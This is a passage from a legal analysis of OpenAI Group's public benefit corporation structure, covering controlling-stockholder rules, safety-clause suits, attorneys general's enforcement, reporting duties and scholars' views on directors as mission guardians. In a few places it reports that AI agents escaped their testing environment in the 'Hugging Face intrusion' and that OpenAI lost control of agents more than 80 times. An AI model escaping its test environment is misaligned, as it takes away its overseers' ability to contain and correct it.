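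The agreement also gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least one director besides Zico Kolter served on its board but not on OpenAI Group's. The Foundation met this condition on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as the bare minimum, since the two boards still overlap almost completely.

The Foundation is the only known holder of more than 2% of OpenAI Group's stock with a legal duty to pursue the mission. If it considered suing, nine of its directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. Christiano's appointment could matter because the Foundation could delegate the decision to a committee of Christiano and Kolter, neither of whom would be a defendant.

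### The Foundation as a controlling stockholder

The Foundation almost certainly counts as a controlling stockholder under the amended § 144, although no court has ruled on this. A stockholder can meet the definition by having the right to choose a majority of a company's directors, whatever the size of its stake, and the Foundation chooses all of OpenAI Group's.

This status matters when the Foundation deals with OpenAI Group, or receives a benefit that other stockholders do not share. Section 144 then protects the transaction if it meets one of these conditions:

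- a committee of disinterested directors, with the power to reject the transaction, approves it;
- the transaction is conditional on a vote of the disinterested stockholders, and a majority of the votes cast approve it;
- the transaction is fair to the company and its stockholders.

If the Foundation tried to buy out all the other stockholders, it would need both approvals unless it could show that the deal was fair.

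OpenAI Group might struggle to form such a committee. Being appointed by a controlling stockholder does not in itself disqualify a director, but sitting on that stockholder's board probably does when the two organizations negotiate with each other. Not For Private Gain states that every OpenAI Group director also sits on the Foundation's board, though some directors serve only the Foundation. If so, no OpenAI Group director would be free of the conflict, and the company would have to put the deal to a stockholder vote or be ready to prove that the deal was fair.

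These rules mainly help investors who think the Foundation has taken too much from the company. The Foundation's duty to use its power for the public benefit comes from nonprofit law, since these rules place no such duty on controlling stockholders.

### Suits over the safety clause

Section 367 covers lawsuits to enforce "the balancing requirement of § 365(a)". A stockholder who claimed that directors had considered revenue when deciding a safety issue would be enforcing Article III of the certificate, which forbids directors from doing so. On a literal reading, § 367 would not apply, and a stockholder with one share could sue even before any stock exchange listing. The protections for directors in §§ 365(b) and 365(c) might not apply either, because both concern the balancing requirement. The safety clause could therefore be much easier to enforce than the statutory duty.

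No court has considered this reading, and the directors would have a good reply to it. If the clause is valid because it settles the § 365(a) balance in advance, a suit to enforce the clause arguably enforces that balance too, in which case the plaintiffs would need 2% of the shares. To avoid that requirement, a plaintiff would have to argue that the clause is compatible with § 365(a) but creates a separate obligation. The literal reading still seems slightly better, because the subchapter defines the term "public benefit provisions" and the legislature could have extended § 367 to those provisions of the certificate, but did not.

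Proving a breach would be harder than getting into court. The plaintiff would need evidence of what the directors considered, and carefully written minutes of a safety discussion would rarely mention revenue.

A stockholder could instead sue under every Delaware board's duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious legal and safety risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Section 367 does not cover such claims, and exculpation does not protect directors who fail to make that effort. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a plaintiff might argue that OpenAI Group's board had no adequate system for learning about agents that escaped during tests. The directors would point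 to the Safety and Security Committee. Courts usually dismiss these claims if the board made a real effort, even a poor one.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Because of § 365(b), people who own no stock have no claim under the subchapter, but they can still sue the company under other laws, for example if a product injures them.

Subchapter XV does not give attorneys general a role in supervising PBCs, although two of them negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. The term "public benefit corporation" can cause confusion because in California it means a type of nonprofit, which the state's attorney general does supervise. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, but this drastic remedy is not specific to PBCs.

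The attorneys general have authority over OpenAI because the Foundation is a charity. They can act if the Foundation's directors misuse its assets or neglect its purpose, which could include failing to use their control over OpenAI Group. The Grunin Center suggests that OpenAI received much of its scrutiny because it is large and visible, and that smaller PBCs that drift from their missions are unlikely to attract as much. An attorney general would also have much less legal basis to intervene in a PBC without a nonprofit parent.

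The attorneys general can also enforce their agreements. California made its agreement with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not with OpenAI Group, so it would most naturally sue the Foundation for a breach. The Foundation could then use its control of OpenAI Group to make the company comply. Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California's decision not to object to the restructuring also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told the state, so the attorney general would have a further argument if any of it proved false.

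California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on different laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape, and obstructed the state's investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

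The complaint names the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, but no individual director. California could have brought the same claims against a conventional corporation. If California wins, the court could order changes to OpenAI's testing without deciding whether the directors met their duty to balance competing interests or obeyed the safety clause. Such a ruling might still help a stockholder who claimed that the board had failed to oversee safety.

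Elon Musk, an early funder and former co-chair of OpenAI, sued in federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave it money. The verdict in May 2026 went against him. Musk did not sue as a stockholder of the PBC, so the case did not test the directors' duties under § 365(a).

### Reports to stockholders and to the public

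Anyone who wants to enforce the mission needs information about how the company pursues it. OpenAI Group has two reporting duties, one under the statute and one under the agreements with the attorneys general.

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it materially affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company has to publish the statement only if its certificate or bylaws require it. Counting from October 2025, OpenAI Group's first statement is due by late October 2027.

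The agreements require a public report every year but specify much less about its contents. OpenAI Group could satisfy both the agreements and § 366 by publishing an annual report that meets the statute's standards, but neither requires it to combine the two reports.

Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI Group had not yet published its first annual report. The company appears not to have published one by early December, more than a month after the anniversary of the restructuring. If the reporting year runs from the restructuring, the report is late, though OpenAI could reply that the agreements set no date for the first report.

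Anthropic, also a Delaware PBC, has published a public benefit report for 2026 and plans to publish one every year. Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the trust that elects most of its directors comments at the end. Anthropic chose the goals and graded itself, so the report is weak evidence of success, but it gives stockholders and critics specific claims to check.

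A stockholder would probably not need to own 2% of the shares to sue for a § 366 statement, because § 367 refers only to § 365(a). Only the attorneys general have a clear right to demand the public report.

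## How far scholars think the form binds OpenAI

Because so few people can sue, OpenAI Group's directors are largely free to decide how much weight to give the mission. Most scholars who have written about the company fear that the directors will give it too little. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, fear that the directors may also give it too much.

### A law for companies coming from the other direction

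Delaware created the PBC for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI already had one and wanted more freedom to make profits. Fried and Reiter recount that OpenAI, in its previous form, told every investor that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt argues that three parts of the law do not work as intended when a company that already has a public purpose becomes a PBC to pursue profit more freely.

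He starts with the protection for directors in § 365(b). In a conventional company, profit is the baseline, and the provision protects directors who depart from it for the public's sake. OpenAI's baseline was the mission, so he argues that the provision now protects directors who depart from the mission for the sake of profit. The text supports him, because § 365(b) covers any informed and disinterested decision about the balance, whichever interest the directors favor. His argument is much weaker on safety and security, where the certificate keeps the mission as the baseline by requiring directors to ignore profit.

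Goldblatt also objects that exculpation protects the decisions that most need policing. Article VIII of OpenAI Group's certificate contains an exculpation clause, so directors without a conflict have little reason to fear damages for neglecting the mission. They could still face an injunction, however, and the clause may not cover a deliberate breach of the safety clause. Section 365(c) stops a court from treating a failure to balance as bad faith, but a director who knowingly weighs revenue in a safety decision has arguably broken a rule in the certificate, not just failed to balance. A court could call that bad faith, which no certificate can exculpate. No court has tested this reading of the statute.

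His remaining complaint is that there is no benchmark for the balance. Critics of the old nonprofit could at least ask whether a decision enriched private investors more than its rules allowed. Because enriching investors is now a legitimate aim, critics can prove very little by answering that question.

Latsonas makes a related point about the OpenAI Charter, which declares that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". He contrasts this with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a famous New York case in which Salmon took a valuable new lease without telling his business partner, Meinhard, and the court made him share it. Meinhard was one person with a definite loss and a right to sue, but there is no such person to enforce a duty to humanity. Section 365(b) goes further and rules out any duty to the mission's beneficiaries as such, and the Charter's phrase does not appear in the certificate's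 mission and safety clause. It is hard to see how the phrase could impose a legal fiduciary duty on OpenAI Group's directors.

Latsonas is less reliable on enforcement, where he wrongly describes attorneys general as general overseers of PBCs. He also writes that Delaware's courts have not defined how directors must balance competing interests. *Drakes Landing*, decided four weeks before his article appeared, still does not settle how much weight each interest gets. The court's deference to directors in that case strengthens his argument.

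### The dispute with the Department of War

Goldblatt doubts that even a stricter statute would address the worst risks, by which he means steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal review and government demands that no private company can resist. His example is from February 2026, when Anthropic refused the terms of the US Department of War and OpenAI signed a contract. OpenAI "did not visibly resist", although its safeguards were more elaborate than Anthropic's. Goldblatt concludes that the difference came from the conviction of Anthropic's leader, who was willing to risk the company's commercial survival, rather than from corporate form.

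That is a broad conclusion to draw from one episode at two companies. OpenAI may have objected in private, or its directors may have believed that the contract served the mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract. If the committee never saw it, the episode is little evidence of how well the committee works, but it supports Goldblatt's claim that the safeguards respond to "the wrong triggers".

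Leaders' convictions are not a stable safeguard either. That same February, the Anthropic leaders who stood up to the government also relaxed a safety commitment under pressure from rivals. Fried and Reiter cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from that month that the company would no longer pause work on dangerous models if a competitor had released a model that was as good or better.

### Employees and suppliers who own stock

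*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation of where commercial pressure comes from. "Amoral drift" is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way public companies shed social commitments. Suppose a company refuses to pollute, and a bidder who would pollute offers a high price for its shares. Many stockholders dislike pollution, but each knows that one small holding will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so they sell. Boards expect this and have their companies pollute first to keep control.

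OpenAI Group's certificate blocks this mechanism. It would still do so after a stock market listing if the Foundation kept its Class N stock, because a bidder who bought every share on the market would not gain the power to appoint directors.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter instead attributes the danger to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. A team of engineers can quit, whereas an ordinary investor can only sell or vote.

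Its example is the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023 and his reinstatement five days later. Employees had a lot of money at stake. During the crisis, some outside investors considered marking their shares down to zero, but a share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once said that losing its servers would effectively paralyze the company.

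The chapter says that this account is partly speculation, since employees may have trusted Altman or thought that the board had blundered. But its conclusion that the PBC form would probably not have prevented the drift is hard to dispute. Section 365 governs what directors weigh and does nothing to keep an engineer from leaving. The incentive has probably grown since, because the restructuring removed the cap on investors' and employees' returns.

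As one remedy, the chapter considers paying employees in stock, with the amount depending on whether the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and whoever did so would control everyone's pay. An engineer whose work might contribute to a disaster in 20 years would also have little to fear from a three-year test.

### Guardians who do too much

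Fried and Reiter call this worry about weak directors the standard critique, and they accept that it may prove right. They also see an opposite risk. They call OpenAI's directors guardians, meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom investors cannot replace. Guardians therefore have no boss, and they have no incentive to steer them because nobody can design a bonus that rewards benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians have twice caused "double trouble", by endangering or harming investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

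Ben & Jerry's is their main case. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an eleven-member board whose nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board oversaw the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever ran its finances and operations. The two sides kept their disputes largely private for two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board objected to sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967.

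At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it published disappointing results at about the same time. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors had set out to end those sales and ended up making them permanent. (Fried discloses that he was himself an expert witness in a related arbitration, which was confidential.)

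The other case is the board's firing of Altman. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in. All but one of the remaining directors stepped down, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think the board may well have made OpenAI less safe.

Some scholars argue that the 2025 restructuring changed little. Directors must ignore investors' interests on safety, but on everything else § 365(a) lets them decide how to weigh profit for stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. A board could lawfully give profit a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each. This discretion supports Goldblatt's view equally well, since the statute would also let a board give profit a weight of 90%.

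#### Are OpenAI's guardians fully insulated?

Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" from investors. In a footnote, they say the stockholders' power to remove directors has "little bite". They are mostly right, since the Foundation can immediately refill each seat. On a board of nine, stockholders would also need two rounds of removals to unseat a majority.

Anthropic's investors had a much stronger power when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. A trust appoints most of Anthropic's directors, and a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". Anthropic has not disclosed how large the majority must be.

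The Foundation's directors are insulated from investors, but the attorneys general can still act against them. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this but doubt that the officials have the will or the means. The guardians in both of their cases eventually lost. Employees and Microsoft defeated OpenAI's board within a week. At Ben & Jerry's, the company that took over from Unilever imposed term limits in December 2025 that removed the chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors soon resigned. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of those limits is in dispute, and that the directors did great damage first. Those points are fair, but the two defeats still suggest that legal insulation gives guardians less power than the phrase implies.

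#### What two cases can show

Fried and Reiter stress that only two companies have ever had fully insulated guardians, and they do not claim that guardians always fail. Each of the two cases also has its own weakness.

The paper itself argues that the Ben & Jerry's boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk. If so, the case is more an example of directors stretching a mission than of a mission backfiring. That should still worry OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI's mission is far easier to stretch. Unilever could also undo the board's decision because power at Ben & Jerry's was divided, whereas the Foundation has far more complete control of OpenAI Group.

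OpenAI's board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and any board might fire a chief executive for that. Fried and Reiter respond that the firing did damage whatever the motive, and that directors answerable to investors would probably have avoided that damage. The board put investors at risk, but as far as anyone can tell they lost little, since the $80 billion valuation followed only three months later.

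The firing is also the central example in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, which treats it as proof that the guardians are weak. Both readings can be true, because the board had enough legal power to start a crisis but too little practical power to win it. Fried and Reiter themselves expect OpenAI's directors to avoid such a fight in the near future, and think the directors may well let profit prevail. Their warning is about future directors, perhaps 20 years from now.

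### Priority for the mission and an official to enforce it

Michael Dorff, who teaches law at UCLA, and Tyler Whitmer, an organizer of Not For Private Gain, thought the form could bind OpenAI if the attorneys general insisted on the right terms. Four months before the restructuring, they argued in Tech Policy Press that the Foundation's power to choose directors would not be enough, because Delaware law allows even those directors "to choose profit over purpose". They made three demands, none of which OpenAI fully met.

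They wanted the certificate to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. The safety clause does so only for safety and security.

Dorff and Whitmer also wanted someone independent and well-resourced to be able to enforce that priority, and suggested the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. There is no commission, but the attorneys general gained more than Dorff and Whitmer had reason to expect from OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the nonprofit without control. According to Not For Private Gain, senior OpenAI Group executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. When OpenAI proposes a transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, the attorneys general can hire experts to assess it at OpenAI's expense. Dorff and Whitmer had feared that the attorneys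 general would be supervising a nonprofit that lacked the power to carry out their orders. The Foundation's power over directors and its committee's power over releases largely resolve that concern on safety, but much less so on ordinary business.

Their last demand, for a certificate that defines safe AGI and a benefit to all, went unmet.

The restructuring also removed two restrictions on AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded it. This left open the possibility of never selling AGI, if that was best for humanity. In November 2025, Whitmer's group called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. In September 2026, it called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" compared with what OpenAI had before.

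Whether officials will enforce the mission is a separate question. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion shows that an attorney general is willing to sue OpenAI, but it does not yet show that one would sue to make directors put the mission first.

### Permission to give up profit

A more modest defense of the form is that it protects directors who want to do the right thing. Fried and Reiter quote a 2017 book on benefit corporations in which Frederick Alexander wrote that if directors act independently and in good faith, courts "are not authorized to reject their balancing decisions".

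Critics answer that this adds almost nothing, because the business judgment rule already protects a conventional board that considers other people's interests. But on Fried and Reiter's account of the law, a PBC's board can make large, open sacrifices of profit year after year, while a conventional board can get away with ones that are modest, subtle or occasional. *Drakes Landing* has since added a firm example, the freedom to sell control without seeking the best price. That freedom matters less at OpenAI Group, where the Foundation can veto a sale.

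Permission matters only if directors want to use it, and Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, offer a reason to think that some will. Drawing on behavioral economics and research on organizations, they argue that a shared purpose can do part of the job stockholders usually do, by keeping managers honest and aligning employees with the organization's goals. On this view, a company whose people believe in its mission needs less outside enforcement.

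Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms in February 2026 is the best evidence that the form permits directors to put other interests ahead of stockholders' returns, although Goldblatt uses it to show that form matters little. Anthropic's certificate has no equivalent of the safety clause, so its directors had only the ordinary balancing duty. The company refused out of conviction, and that duty let it do so with little fear of a stockholder suit.

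The reply is that the statute allowed Anthropic's directors to refuse the terms but did not require them to, and it would have protected them equally if they had accepted. Legal protection also does not help directors against people who can pressure them without going to court. The employees who forced Altman's return never sued anyone. They believed in OpenAI's purpose and held valuable stock, so it is difficult to count them as evidence for or against Hwang and Lund.

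### Where the authors agree and what divides them

None of these authors argues that § 365 alone can make a board put its mission first. Several look to government to do what the form cannot. Goldblatt thinks OpenAI's structure can at least make failures visible and costly, which could prepare the way for federal rules. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter says that if citizens believe AI poses serious threats, they should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Fried and Reiter add a practical reason for government to act: if one company's guardians abandon a profitable but dangerous project, a rival without guardians will pick it up.

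Their disagreement about OpenAI depends largely on facts that outsiders do not have, such as why the board fired Altman. If the board acted mainly to protect the mission, Fried and Reiter have a real second case. If it had simply stopped believing what he told it, their only case is an ice cream company.

Another question is why the Safety and Security Committee made two formal requests to delay a model. If the committee held back a lucrative release because of a serious danger, the priority that Dorff and Whitmer asked for has worked at least once, without the disaster that Fried and Reiter fear. If it was waiting for routine test results, Goldblatt's doubts about formal checkpoints look stronger.
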